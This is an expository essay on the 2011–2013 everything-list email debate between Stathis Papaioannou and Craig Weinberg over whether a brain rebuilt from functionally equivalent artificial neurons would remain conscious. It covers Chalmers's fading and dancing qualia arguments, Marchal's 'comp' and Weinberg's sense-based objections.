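# The debate between Stathis Papaioannou and Craig Weinberg on consciousness and functionalism

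## The everything-list and how the debate began

Starting in 2011, Stathis Papaioannou and Craig Weinberg argued on the everything-list, a public email discussion group, about whether a brain rebuilt from artificial parts would still be conscious. Papaioannou said it would, as long as the new parts did the same job as the old ones. Weinberg held that experience belongs to living matter itself, and that nobody can produce it by copying what brain cells do to one another. The exchange is an informal instance of a long dispute over functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Much of their debate concerns a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers had written about, in which artificial substitutes replace a person's neurons one by one.

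### The list and its standing topic

The everything-list is a forum, archived on Google Groups, for discussing consciousness and theories on which all possible universes exist. In July 2011, Bruno Marchal, a regular contributor who posted from a Université libre de Bruxelles address, described its members in *RE: bruno list*, a thread that Jesse Mazer (2011) had opened. Marchal wrote that they were open-minded about computationalism, Max Tegmark's idea that reality is at bottom mathematical, and "everything exists" theories such as Hugh Everett's many-worlds account of quantum mechanics.

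Machine minds came up so often largely because of Marchal's work. He reasoned from an assumption, which the list called "comp", that a person could survive with a suitable computer in place of the brain. Comp has three parts, all of which Weinberg (2012) rejected in *Sane2004 Step One*. The first is "yes, doctor", the willingness to let a surgeon fit a digital brain. The second is the Church thesis, the claim that one kind of machine, the universal computer, can carry out any computation. The third is arithmetical realism, the view that statements about the natural numbers are true or false whatever anyone thinks.

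Marchal concluded from these that matter cannot be basic. His argument uses a universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program by doing a little of each in turn. An enormous number of those computations pass through a given person's present state of mind. On Marchal's account, physics is the statistical result of all of these together. He held that nobody has to build the dovetailer, because the truths of arithmetic already contain its every step. Brent Meeker, another member, objected that nobody knows of a computation that happens without matter, in the thread that Constantine Pseudonymous (2011) had opened as *Bruno's blasphemy*.

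Years later, Marchal called himself publicly agnostic about whether comp is true and said that he defended only the logical point about what follows if it is. He was writing in a thread that ghi...@gmail.com (2014) opened as *So, a new kind of non-boolean, non-digital, computer architecture*, where his correspondent had asked why anyone would say yes to the doctor without knowing whether the materials and the design were right. Marchal answered that the reasons are private, and that some people would accept because they would otherwise die and wanted to see their grandchildren grow up.

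The quarrel between Papaioannou and Weinberg needs very little of this metaphysics. They had already parted at "yes, doctor".

### Functionalism, qualia and zombies

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that tissue damage brings on and that makes a person wince, complain and avoid the cause. A creature with no nerve cells could be in pain if something inside it played the same role. Computationalism is the view that a suitable computation is enough for a mind, so a detailed enough computer simulation of your brain would have experiences. Someone could accept functionalism and reject computationalism by thinking, for example, that an artificial neuron could do a real neuron's job but that no digital program could compute what the job requires.

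List members did not always distinguish the two. Mazer explained functionalism to Weinberg in terms of a digital simulation that would behave like the real brain and have the same mental properties. Weinberg had taken the word to mean confidence that a fairly superficial network of logical nodes would be enough. Some of their early disagreement was about this difference. Weinberg was willing to say that a substitute with real DNA, real ions and real sensitivity to neurotransmitters (the chemicals that pass signals between neurons) might work, and Mazer had to explain that he meant a device with nothing biological inside it.

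Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Weinberg's usual example was colour. He wrote in *Bruno's blasphemy* that no quantitative expression would ever convey blue to a mind whose brain had never seen it, because a wavelength is a measurement, not the colour one sees.

A zombie, in the philosopher's sense, is a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. A zombie that burns its hand pulls it back, swears and asks for ice, but feels nothing. Descartes had an earlier, related idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, he thought that a body that had suddenly lost its mind might go on breathing and digesting for a while, and might even walk or sing mindlessly, but that its behaviour would lack characteristically human features. On the everything-list, people mostly raised zombies as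 an unwelcome consequence of an opponent's view. In August 2011, replying to Weinberg (2011) in *Turing Machines*, Marchal said that a suitable program would develop qualia and talk about them much as we do, so anyone who denied that it had qualia would have to treat it as a zombie.

### July 2011

The thread *Bruno's blasphemy* began on 5 July 2011, when Constantine Pseudonymous complained that Marchal put consciousness before matter and so violated naturalism. Russell Standish, a visiting professor of mathematics at the University of New South Wales, corrected him, saying that Marchal assumed only that consciousness results from running some computer program and that the rest followed from this assumption. Weinberg first posted in the thread on 8 July, in answer to Meeker's remark about computation without matter. He wrote that all computation is both material and immaterial. He argued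 that an abacus does not count itself, and that someone conscious has to read the result before it means anything.

Meeker replied the same day by asking whether a person would stay conscious if computationally equivalent circuits replaced part of their brain. The list would debate this question for months. Weinberg said that it depended on the material, and that he thought the parts would have to be biological tissue for anything like human consciousness. Meeker answered that tissue consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, just as computer chips do, and asked why anything beyond the inputs and outputs should matter. Weinberg replied that a cadaver consists of the same particles, and that one could feed it through an artificial gut and give it a recorded voice without making it a person. This reply is weaker than it looks, because such a cadaver would not respond to the world as a living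 person does, and Meeker had asked about parts that respond exactly as the originals did.

Others joined in, including Jason Resch, who argued on 9 July that only organisation separates living from non-living matter, and pointed to artificial retinas that already let people see. Weinberg accepted that a living nervous system can learn to use such a prosthesis, but denied that this showed anything about replacing the part of the brain that does the seeing.

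Weinberg said most about himself to Resch. He wrote that he had thought about these questions all his life and had started out as a strict materialist, so he knew how to make sense of the world that way, but he now thought that it left out half the story. He kept a blog, mostly on this subject, and apologised for being "naturally wordy and obnoxious" about it. He acknowledged that he was not a mathematician, but his ambitions were large. On 14 July he told Mazer that he really wanted to discuss a "fundamental reordering of the cosmos", and that he had come to the list to find out whether the map would work.

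By then Mazer had brought up the philosopher Chalmers. Weinberg had been looking at Chalmers's argument and said that he generally liked his perspective. He accepted the principle behind the argument, that consciousness goes with the organisation of a system, but he counted molecular structure as part of the organisation, which greatly weakens the principle. On 12 July Mazer asked him directly whether replacing a person's neurons one by one with functionally indistinguishable substitutes would change the person's qualia while the person went on behaving as before and reporting no difference.

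The discussion moved to *bruno list* the next day, perhaps because Weinberg had been getting an error whenever he tried to answer Mazer's last post. Mazer wanted to settle whether such substitutes could leave behaviour unchanged before discussing qualia, but Weinberg would not separate the two questions. Marchal, meanwhile, was having trouble with Weinberg's vocabulary and asked what "perpendicular topologies" were. After several paragraphs of explanation, he replied that he found the matter even less clear.

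Papaioannou's earliest known reply to Weinberg is dated 19 July 2011, eleven days after Meeker's question. He was responding to Weinberg's suggestion to Mazer that a brain composed largely of cells without DNA might not be conscious in the way a person is. Papaioannou pointed out that a neuron stripped of its DNA would keep working normally for at least a few minutes. He asked whether, if this happened throughout the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, the person would go blind and fail to notice. Weinberg answered within the day that vision might change in any number of ways, and that finding out would require experiments.

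Papaioannou did not think this addressed the point. On 20 July he told Weinberg to forget about consciousness for the moment and think of the brain as he would a car with new spark plugs. He then asked for a yes or no answer on whether identically functioning neurons would leave the brain's behaviour, and therefore its consciousness, the same. His manner was quite unlike Weinberg's. He kept his first messages to Weinberg short and on this one point, and wrote nothing about himself.

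### The later threads

The two went on through August. Threads in which they answer each other include the following.

- From 19 July 2011, *bruno list*: whether neurons could lose their DNA, or give way to artificial ones, with no change in experience.
- 5 September 2012, *Sane2004 Step One*: how much of a brain's function a machine could take over, and what test would give such a machine away.
- 27 September 2012, Weinberg (2012), *Forget Zombies, Let's Talk Torture*: a scenario of capture and torture, with Weinberg's claim that a computer recovers once someone replaces a burnt-out part and that a living organism does not.
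- 13 and 14 October 2012, Resch (2012), *Continuous Game of Life*: whether Chalmers's argument takes functionalism for granted.

They also wrote to each other in April 2012, in a thread called "Primitive Awareness and Symmetry".

The difference between Papaioannou's interest and Marchal's is clearest in the first of the September threads. In it, Weinberg explained why he rejected comp's basic assumptions. He called "Yes, doctor" sleight of hand, because anyone who agrees that a person is nothing but brain function, and that other devices can perform that function, has already agreed to the conclusion. He objected that the Church thesis leaves out what does the computing and how data gets in or out, and he called arithmetical realism a shot in the dark. He imagined a trillion people using notebooks, pencils and cell phones to carry out the computation that was supposed to be somebody's mind,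 and asked where in all this activity that person's experience would come in.

Standish denied that "yes, doctor" was a trick. He said it was simply the assumption, stated as openly as possible, and that a person who rejected it need not accept anything that followed. Weinberg replied that he was entitled to attack the premises of a theory that competed with his own worldview. Both were right on this point. A valid argument gives no reason to believe its premises, and Marchal had never said that it did.

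Papaioannou set all of this aside. He wrote that everyone knew Weinberg did not accept the first assumption, so the rest of Marchal's argument was irrelevant to him. But "despite multiple posts", Papaioannou still could not tell how much of a brain's function Weinberg thought a machine could replace. A robot could surely push a button for a living, he wrote, and it could push faster on hearing the word "faster". He asked how far one could go on adding abilities in this way before people could tell that the robot was not human. By then the two had been corresponding for nearly fourteen months, and Papaioannou was still trying to find out whether Weinberg expected an artificial brain to behave differently or only to feel differently.

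In October the subject came up almost by accident, when Resch posted a link to a smooth, lifelike version of the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which patterns grow and move on a grid. Weinberg asked at what point the blobs would begin to have experiences. Standish said that if comp were true, some such patterns would be conscious, though they would have to be astronomically large, and that their mass and chemistry would not matter. Papaioannou then brought up Chalmers, and he and Weinberg returned to discussing neurons.

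Their latest confirmed exchange dates from 14 October 2012, though they may have written to each other after that. In October 2013, Papaioannou (2013) was still defending the argument from replaced neurons, this time to Meeker. He had said that if a prosthesis with different qualia replaced 99 per cent of the neurons, the remaining 1 per cent would notice. Meeker remarked that Papaioannou seemed to be agreeing with Weinberg that each neuron alone is conscious. Papaioannou answered that the surviving neurons are part of a system, and that the system would notice.

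## Papaioannou's argument from replacing neurons

Papaioannou was using this argument well before Weinberg joined the list. In *Wernicke's aphasia and the CRA*, a thread on another mailing list, extropy-chat, Papaioannou (2009) described replacing a brain one neuron at a time with electronic parts that give the same output for the same input. He expected the resulting brain to have the same consciousness as well as behaviour. The philosopher John Searle had considered this procedure and thought that behaviour might stay the same while consciousness changed, but Papaioannou wrote that a paper by Chalmers "shows why this is impossible".

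### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended a weaker claim, the principle of "organizational invariance": any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of functional organisation lists a number of components, the states each can be in, and how each one's state depends on the earlier states of all of them and on outside input. It doesn't include what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thought that in a brain the level of single neurons was probably detailed enough.

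If the principle is false, there could be a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons, organised exactly as Chalmers's brain is, that experiences nothing. Chalmers imagined a series of cases leading from himself to this robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, and transducers convert incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and the chip's output back again. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and can signal to each other directly. This continues until no neurons remain. Since the robot has no experiences, Chalmers's experiences must either vanish all at once along the way or fade.

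Chalmers thought it very unlikely that conscious experience would vanish all at once. If it did, replacing a single neuron with a chip would remove a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. He knew of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump.

To show what fading would involve, Chalmers described Joe, who is halfway along the series and is watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he experiences a pale pink, a distant rumble and a mild twinge. He is sincere and rational, and his mind works as well as Chalmers's, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Some real people are blind and deny it, but Chalmers attributed their mistake to impaired reasoning, and Joe's reasoning is unimpaired. Chalmers concluded that experience most likely does not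 fade at all, in which case the robot is conscious too.

The robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red, and he offered a second thought experiment against this possibility. If the two ends of the series differ that much, two systems somewhere along it must have noticeably different experiences although at most a tenth of their parts differ. Surgeons could install the chips for that tenth in a person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flip would turn the person's red experience blue or back again, so that the colours "dance", but the person would notice nothing, because the brain's organisation is the same whichever circuit is running. Chalmers found this much harder to accept than Joe's case, since the person could be staring at an apple when its apparent colour changed.

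He granted that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible, and argued only that we have good reason to think they do not occur in the actual world. He also admitted that the argument has gaps. For example, it does not rule out a shift between two neighbouring shades of dark red, which might go unnoticed. Philosophers still take the fading argument seriously. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, called it perhaps the strongest argument for its conclusion, even though he set out to resist it.

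### The argument in steps

Papaioannou's version, put together from his messages, runs as follows.

1. A device could take a neuron's place and affect the neighbouring neurons just as the original did. Such a device is a functional equivalent.
2. The neighbours would then fire as they would have fired anyway, and so would the neurons that control the muscles, including the muscles that produce speech.
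3. The same is true of the second replacement and of every later one, so the person's behaviour never changes.
4. If experience depended on the material, the person would at some stage have lost one kind of experience, such as sight, while behaving normally and believing that nothing was missing. This person would be a partial zombie.
5. Partial zombies are absurd.
6. Experience therefore goes with function, and a brain of functional equivalents has the experiences of the original.

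Mazer gave the fullest defence of the first two steps in July 2011. He argued that neurons affect one another only locally, so what happens inside a cell can influence the rest of the brain only through what crosses the cell's boundary. A device that releases the same neurotransmitters at the same moments, and produces the same electromagnetic fields, could therefore have anything inside it. It would not even need to make its own neurotransmitters, because tiny machines could refill its supply. In October 2012 Papaioannou added that the match need only be approximate, because the brain keeps working even though real neurons change from moment to moment. Weinberg denied that anything much unlike a neuron could be its functional equivalent, and Papaioannou asked what physical law such a device would break.

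Papaioannou applied the argument to the visual cortex in an April 2012 message to Meeker. Removing the visual cortex makes a person blind. He imagined replacing it with a device that exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain at the cut edge, and supposed for the sake of argument that the device contributes nothing to consciousness. Suppose, in an example that is not his, that someone holds up an apple. The device receives signals from the eyes and passes on what the cortex would have passed on, so the parts of the brain that handle speech and movement receive their usual input. The patient says "That's a red apple", reaches for it accurately and, if asked, is quite sure of seeing it. On the view that sight requires living tissue, the patient is blind.

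Papaioannou called this absurd because it would apply to everyone. If partial zombies were possible, he told Meeker, we might be partial zombies ourselves. But a conscious being is supposed to differ from a zombie in at least knowing that it is conscious, even if it cannot prove this to others. Without that knowledge, he thought, nothing would distinguish the two, so "either zombies are impossible or consciousness is impossible". This claim is stronger than the one Chalmers made about Joe, and harder to defend. If I could be wrong about whether I can see, then I know less about my own mind than I thought, which is disturbing but not contradictory.

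Papaioannou sometimes argued as if the patient could notice the loss but be unable to report it. In October 2012 he told Weinberg that if consciousness changed and behaviour did not, there would be a person who felt that he had changed but could not stop his vocal cords from saying that he had not. Searle had described almost the same thing, a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly naming the colour of the object in front of him. Papaioannou called the situation "really weird" and took the point no further. Chalmers had argued against this possibility. The patient's horror would have to correspond to something in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely did not attribute the horror to the chips. If Chalmers is right, the patient could not notice the loss.

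Meeker agreed that zombies are impossible but objected to Papaioannou's argument that if there could be zombies, there could be zombie brain parts. He said this treats being a zombie as a property of parts, whereas quarks and electrons have no experiences, yet a suitable arrangement of them is a conscious person. Papaioannou answered that by a zombie part he meant one that copies what the tissue does but not what it contributes to consciousness. If Meeker thought the brain as a whole would stay conscious with one such part, Papaioannou asked him to imagine replacing everything except a single neuron. Replacing that last neuron would make the brain a complete zombie, and putting it back would suddenly restore full consciousness. Meeker again warned him not to confuse contributing to consciousness with having it. Papaioannou agreed with him about quarks, which he thought were neither conscious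 nor zombies.

### A single particle

The argument against partial zombies leaves one possibility open, that consciousness disappears all at once. Russell Standish raised this on the everything-list in March 2010. He could not see why Chalmers found it so bizarre that replacing one neuron might end consciousness. He wrote that if you pull a network apart link by link, there will be one link whose removal disconnects it, just as one straw breaks the camel's back.

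Papaioannou replied to Standish on 16 March. He noted that Chalmers thought partial zombies absurd but not full zombies, so it might seem that swapping one neuron could turn a conscious person straight into a full zombie. But he argued that a neuron's parts could also be replaced one at a time with functional equivalents, and that qualia could not fade during this process for the same reason that they cannot fade as the brain's neurons are replaced. They would have to vanish when a single indivisible component was swapped. He asked whether Standish was prepared to say that one subatomic particle in his brain might make the difference between consciousness and zombiehood.

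This is a good reply, although Standish could have said yes. The comparison with a network helps him less than it seems. When the last link goes, the network stops doing something it did before, which explains the sudden change. But when a functional equivalent replaces a particle or a neuron, only the experience is supposed to disappear, while everything else continues as before.

### Asking the patient

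Papaioannou usually preferred to talk about medicine when debating Weinberg. On 27 September 2012 Weinberg asked whether he really expected replacing a brain to be no more problematic than replacing any other body part. Papaioannou replied that a more complicated part would be harder to copy but the principle was the same. He said you fit the device, ask the patient how he feels, watch his behaviour and run tests. If the patient says he feels normal, and his behaviour and results are normal, you have succeeded.

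Two days later he proposed a stricter version. One researcher would switch the implant in and out of circuit without telling the patient or a second researcher, who would study the patient's behaviour. If neither the patient nor the second researcher could find any difference, the implant worked. Weinberg said this was not good enough. He wanted the device to take over each hemisphere of the brain in turn and then both, for several months at a time, before the patient went back to the original brain and decided whether the procedure was safe. He expected all such attempts to end in coma, psychosis or death.

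Papaioannou's test is almost exactly the switch from the dancing qualia argument, and Chalmers had already pointed out that performing that experiment would be pointless because we know how it would turn out. If the implant is a functional equivalent, the patient will report no change, whether or not the experience has changed. Weinberg's longer trial has the same weakness, since the patient would form the same memories of those months as the original brain would have. Either test would still be useful because it could show that an implant is not a functional equivalent, and Weinberg expected implants to fail. But a pass is evidence of unchanged experience only for someone who already rejects partial zombies.

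### Why we did not evolve as zombies

Papaioannou also had an argument from evolution. In *Primitive Awareness and Symmetry*, Weinberg (2012) told another member, William Buckley, that experience serves no purpose in a mechanism. Weinberg cited blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. He added that evolution would have done more for us by letting us teleport or breathe fire. Papaioannou replied on the same day, 2 April, that consciousness gives no evolutionary advantage, so it has to be a side effect of behaving as conscious creatures do. Otherwise, he asked, "why did we not evolve as zombies?"

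Weinberg answered that existence is a subcategory of awareness. He said that evolution is a by-product of physics, and that physics is only the "back end" of a whole whose front end is awareness. He argued that calling consciousness a side effect of something else assumes that mechanism comes first. He ended by quoting the physicist Max Planck, who regarded consciousness as fundamental and matter as derivative.

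Weinberg did not mention blindsight in this answer, but he used it again the next day against Meeker, who had said that the evolutionary advantage of perception was obvious. Weinberg said that unconscious computation would give the same advantage. Blindsight does suggest that some visual processing can happen without experience. It is not an example of a partial zombie, though, because people with blindsight say they cannot see, and they manage much less well than sighted people.

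Papaioannou and Weinberg both thought that natural selection could not favour experience as such, though they seemed not to notice how much they agreed on this. Papaioannou defended the view on 4 April against Evgenii Rudnyi, who had brought up Jeffrey Gray's idea that consciousness helps the brain to detect errors at a late stage. Papaioannou replied that a zombie could detect the same errors, and since it behaves just like a conscious being, natural selection cannot favour one over the other. He saw two possible explanations for why we are not zombies. One was that zombies are impossible, because consciousness is just a side effect of intelligent behaviour. The other was that zombies are possible, but the mechanism that happened to evolve for producing intelligent behaviour has consciousness as a side effect. He thought the second explanation possible but not plausible.

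The neuron argument concerns only replacements that keep the brain's organisation as it was. A machine that behaved like a person but worked on quite different principles could be a zombie even if every step of the argument is right. Papaioannou therefore went beyond what the argument supports when he told Meeker on 9 April that consciousness "arises necessarily from intelligent behaviour".

### Neurons and computers

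The argument shows only what would follow if something did a neuron's job, not that a digital computer could do it. Chalmers considered the objection that what neurons do might not be computable. He saw little evidence for this and pointed out that it would not affect his principle. If no silicon system could have the organisation of a brain, the principle would not apply to silicon systems.

Papaioannou came close to drawing this distinction in the extropy-chat discussion of December 2009. His correspondent had cited an experiment with quail and chicken neurons and doubted that anyone understood neurons well enough for the argument to work. Papaioannou answered that quail neurons were apparently not functional equivalents of chicken neurons, and that one person's neurons might not be functional equivalents of another's. He had never believed that a map of the brain's connections would be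 enough to copy a mind. A proper model might have to include molecules, which would take extremely fine scanning and enormous computing power. But he thought a computer model should be possible "unless there is something fundamentally non-computable in the brain", and that this was enough to make the case for functionalism.

He stated the condition but based functionalism on the computer model, which functionalism does not need. Someone could accept Papaioannou's whole argument and still refuse the digital brain that Marchal's doctor offered.

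## Weinberg's sense-based view and his replies

Weinberg would have refused that brain too, but his reasons applied to much more than computers. He thought physics describes only the outside of things, and that all matter also has an inside, which consists of sensing and intending. On this sense-based view, a brain made of substitute parts has the wrong inside, however well the parts work.

### Sense and motive

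In July 2011 Resch asked Weinberg what he meant by "sensorimotive", because the definitions he had looked up did not seem to fit. Weinberg replied in Mazer's *bruno list* thread that everything nerves do is either sense, which is input, or motive, which is output. He avoided the word "motor" because changing your mind is also an output, even if no muscle moves. He then extended the idea to physics, saying that nerves do what all matter does, in a much more developed form. A week later he sketched a rough scale from detection in physical things, through sense in chemistry, feeling in living things and emotion in animals, to thought in nervous systems. On this account, human consciousness is the combined awareness of the neurons themselves.

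The inside Weinberg had in mind is experience, not the space within a cell. If you imagine a glowing blue chair, he wrote, no scan at any magnification will find the chair in your skull. He thought physical processes are only the exterior of experience, "like clothing". Resch asked what then causes a person to say "I am imagining a blue chair". Weinberg said that the feeling does, by seeking to fulfil itself through the impulse to speak. Resch objected that physical effects must have physical causes, unless the theory is a form of dualism, which treats mind and matter as different kinds of thing. Weinberg thought of mind and matter as opposite sides of one thing.

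He applied this literally to the body. He told Meeker that muscles "move themselves in sympathy with neuronal motivation" rather than being moved by neurons. Resch pointed out that muscles must sympathise with electrons too, since Luigi Galvani had made dead frogs' legs twitch with electricity. Weinberg called this a good point, but said that the muscle was still contracting itself. It is hard to see what could count against this description, because it fits whatever the muscle does.

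In *Turing Machines* in August, Weinberg treated electromagnetic fields in the same way. If several people shared a feeling and moved together, a distant observer might conclude that a field between them was pushing them. He suggested that molecules and cells also act together because they share a sense, and that the field is only something we infer. His reason was that we detect fields only through their effects on matter, which is true but does not suggest that matter feels anything.

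Meeker had already asked for evidence. Weinberg replied indirectly, in a message to Resch. He argued that we could not detect experience from outside even if it were there, and that we know we have it. Since we feel through a nervous system made of neurons, he saw no reason to presume that our feelings do not come from theirs. A member who posted as 1Z offered the "grain problem" as a reason. A patch of blue looks smooth and single, while the brain activity behind it consists of a huge number of separate events. Even without this difficulty, Weinberg's argument would show only that neurons might have feelings.

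Showing that neurons feel would not be enough to defeat Papaioannou's argument either. Mazer, who was defending the neuron-replacement argument, leaned towards the idea that every physical process comes with some very basic qualia, though he thought complex experience might still need an adaptive system such as a brain. Someone who holds this view can say that silicon also has basic qualia, and that the right organisation would turn them into human ones. Weinberg therefore needed a further claim, that inorganic matter can have only inorganic qualia. He supported it by observing that in four billion years nothing inorganic on Earth had come to life or become conscious. Mazer answered that nothing inorganic had evolved by natural selection either, yet natural selection depends only on how a system is organised.

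### The glove and the abacus

Weinberg explained his view to Mazer by describing a glove that is white on the outside and feels like latex on the inside. As you move your hand, you feel shapes and textures, while anyone watching sees patterns appear on the surface. When you clench your fist, the glove becomes transparent, but your hand goes numb. He said Mazer was claiming that any glove that produced the same patterns must also feel the same to the hand. Weinberg thought a substitute glove would have to be physically similar to the original, and that only the wearer could tell whether it was similar enough.

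The glove comparison illustrates well why nobody can observe another person's experience, but it leaves out what makes the replacement argument difficult to answer. A glove's wearer is separate from it and can complain if a new one feels wrong. When a surgeon replaces part of a brain, any complaint has to come from the brain itself, and a functionally equivalent part leaves the patient's speech unchanged.

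Weinberg also compared a digital simulation to an abacus, saying it was just a pattern on the beads. If the abacus were gigantic and you looked at it from a helicopter, he wrote, you could make the beads look like anything you wanted, but there would be no experience in it beyond whatever belongs to the beads. Resch replied that the state of an abacus is a number, whereas a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, is a "self-directed" process. Weinberg answered that anything self-directed was conscious by definition. Resch withdrew the "self" and said he meant only that nobody has to push the beads.

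Resch also denied that machines deal only in quantities. A program might test whether a number is prime and record the answer as 1 or 0. The next program that reads this digit treats it as a property of the number rather than an amount. He thought that suitable processing might represent colours in a similar way. That is a fair answer to the complaint about quantities, but representing blue may not be the same as experiencing it, and Weinberg doubted that it was.

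In *Turing Machines*, Resch tried a much larger example. He imagined God using a Turing machine to update the position of every particle in a universe, and asked whether stars would form, life would evolve, and intelligent beings would end up arguing about qualia. Colin Hales, another member, rejected every step, arguing that a computed model of fire is not fire. Weinberg agreed almost entirely. He said such a universe would have no gravity or molecules, only ones and zeros that were meaningless until somebody converted them into something we can sense. But Hales objected only to computationalism, since he expected that an inorganic brain could think if it had real electrical activity of the kind that brains have.

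Weinberg had made much the same point about simulation to Mazer in July. A film about a roast beef sandwich will not feed you, he wrote, and a fluorescent tube in the fireplace will not keep you warm. Mazer asked him to consider a robot whose limbs move according to the motion of water in a hidden tank. If a good enough simulation replaces the tank, the robot moves exactly as before. Both were right about their own examples, because a simulation can replace something that controls but not something that nourishes or heats. The examples do not establish whether consciousness is more like control or more like nourishment and heat.

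### Nothing short of a neuron

Weinberg's most direct reply to neuron replacement was to deny that anything could be functionally equivalent to a neuron yet differ from it in a way that mattered. He thought only a brain could work exactly like a brain. He told Mazer that you could make an amazing model of DNA out of string, but it would not do what DNA does, and anything that did everything DNA does would just be DNA. He considered an artificial neuron pretty much a cell if another organism could kill it, eat it and digest it completely.

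Mazer had argued that only what crosses a cell's boundary can affect the cells around it. Weinberg objected that people's bodies often reject tissue from other people. Resch pointed out that a body rejects foreign tissue because it detects a difference, and Mazer added that it detects this difference through molecules the tissue gives off. The thought experiment supposes there is no such difference to detect.

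Papaioannou stressed on 20 July that an artificial neuron need only interact normally with its neighbours, not pass every possible test. An electron microscope might easily show what was missing from his example of a neuron without DNA, he said, but its neighbours would detect no change for a few minutes. Weinberg answered that chickens can walk for a while without a head, but that this does not make air a viable substitute for one. Meeker said it did show that a chicken does not need its head to walk. Papaioannou told Weinberg that he had failed to address the point, and Weinberg then asked whether empty buildings that sent out empty cars to drive convincingly around the streets would be a city.

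Weinberg's replies change the case Papaioannou described. String and air do not affect neighbouring neurons as a neuron does, and a cell that another animal could digest has many properties that Papaioannou did not require. Weinberg also said that the more similar a substitute's material is to the original, the better it functions. 1Z replied that a brass key can replace an iron one.

Weinberg did better when he told 1Z that nobody knows which aspects of a neuron are relevant, and that anyone who claims an artificial neuron is equivalent has the burden of proof. That is a sensible attitude to any actual device. Meeker helped Weinberg's case by pointing out that real neurons grow and change in response to what happens to them, so a device that always computed the same function would probably impair learning and memory. Meeker concluded that the device's response would have to depend on the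 history of its inputs. Weinberg was pleased and said that Meeker was getting closer to his view, since neurons are alive, learn and grow. But 1Z replied that machines can learn too. Meeker's point makes a functional equivalent harder to build but gives no reason to think it impossible.

### Implants and their user

Resch, who had already mentioned artificial retinas, added artificial cochleas (the cochlea is the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals) and called both real counterexamples. Weinberg still regarded them as prostheses for a nervous system, not replacements for neurons. He wrote that he could replace a car's engine with horses but could not replace a horse's brain with a car engine. Resch asked at what point replacement would "magically" stop working. Weinberg asked in return at what point cancer magically stops you from waking up.

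Resch answered that cancer cells do not do the work of healthy cells, whereas the imagined implants would. He added that an artificial retina replaces neurons that process signals and count as an extension of the brain, and he asked what made the neurons further in so different. Weinberg had said that a neuron can use an artificial neuron, but a person can do so only through a living neuron. Resch asked whether someone with only one living neuron left would still be conscious.

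Weinberg used the same idea against Papaioannou, who had compared replacing neurons with changing a car's spark plugs. Weinberg asked whether the replaceable parts of a car include the driver. He also said that nobody had survived for more than seven years with an artificial heart, which is a simple pump compared with even a single neuron.

Weinberg was right that the implants prove less than Resch wanted, since they only pass signals to a living brain. But any given part of the brain is also used by the rest, and Weinberg did not say which part is the driver. When he asked in October 2012 what would learn to use an artificial "you", Papaioannou replied, in a thread Weinberg had started about torture, that "you" are many parts working together and are not in any special spot in the brain.

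### Gradual loss

Weinberg told Mazer on 12 July 2011 that having one's neurons replaced would be more like dementia than the fading qualia Chalmers described. He said that connections between different aspects of the self would weaken, and that the remaining tissue might strengthen its own connections and route around the implants as if they were damage. Mazer replied that this abandoned the premise that the substitutes were functional equivalents.

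Two days later Weinberg described the patient's condition in more detail. He said the patient would gradually lose consciousness, while what remained of it had more and more technology at its disposal. The patient would not be able to remember their own name, but when somebody asked for it, a meaningless word would come to mind for no reason. If that word is the right name, the patient answers correctly and the listener has no reason to worry. Weinberg's description is very close to that of a partial zombie, although his patient seems to know that something is wrong.

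Weinberg soon went back to predicting visible symptoms. On 22 July he told Papaioannou that function should survive as long as the living cells could communicate well through the artificial ones, which he called pegs. If the replacement continued, though, he expected dementia, catatonia or a zombie-like state that other people would probably recognise. Meeker called this incoherent. He argued that if the pegs pass on signals properly, they could replace every neuron except those that carry signals from the senses or to the muscles. The person would still act the same and report feeling the same, so the result would be a zombie with no symptoms.

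Weinberg then imagined someone with a hundred friends on a social network. Bots take over the friends' accounts one by one and post slightly unconvincing updates, until the person loses interest. 1Z asked why slightly unconvincing updates would count as an exact functional replacement. Weinberg said that the network still worked but that the conversation on it was getting worse, and that "degradation is preserved with high fidelity". Meeker called this a contradiction. Weinberg asked whether it was also a contradiction to have a bad conversation over clear telephones.

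A conversation on a clear line goes badly because of what the speakers say, but the pegs are supposed to send exactly what the neurons would have sent. Meeker asked where the badness would come from, and Weinberg said the shrinking number of real neurons. In the same message he said that there would be no zombie because no artificial cell could be functionally identical to a real one. The prediction of dementia therefore depends on his earlier claim that functional equivalents are impossible, so it cannot independently support that claim.

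### The prisoner and the burnt brain

On 27 September 2012 Weinberg tried a new argument, a thought experiment in which a totalitarian regime has captured you and will keep torturing you until you become "one of them". Your own side has given you a "Chalmers" device, which predicts the mental states of everyone in the room and gives you the best lines, gestures and sobs. Weinberg asked what law limits how good acting can be, so that beyond some point you actually have to "love Big Brother". If there is no such law, perfect behaviour does not require the feeling that normally accompanies it.

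Papaioannou agreed that a perfect actor might or might not believe what he was saying. But he called acting "top-down" replacement, whereas his own argument was about "bottom-up" replacement, which means replacing part of the brain so that neither you nor anyone else notices a difference. The distinction is a good one, because the prisoner's device copies the behaviour of a convert but leaves the prisoner free to go on hating the regime. His brain is organised quite differently from a convert's, so the neuron-replacement argument doesn't imply that the two feel the same. The example creates some difficulty for Papaioannou's broader claim that intelligent behaviour necessarily brings consciousness, though he could have said that a device able to produce a convert's every word might have a convert's experiences.

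John Mikes, another member, had been in a similar situation. The political police arrested him in 1944 because they correctly suspected he belonged to the anti-Nazi underground. He convinced them that he was a neutral graduate student, and after three days they released him to inform on his friends, which he never did. He deceived the police without such a device, using what he called a skill that came from the pressure to survive.

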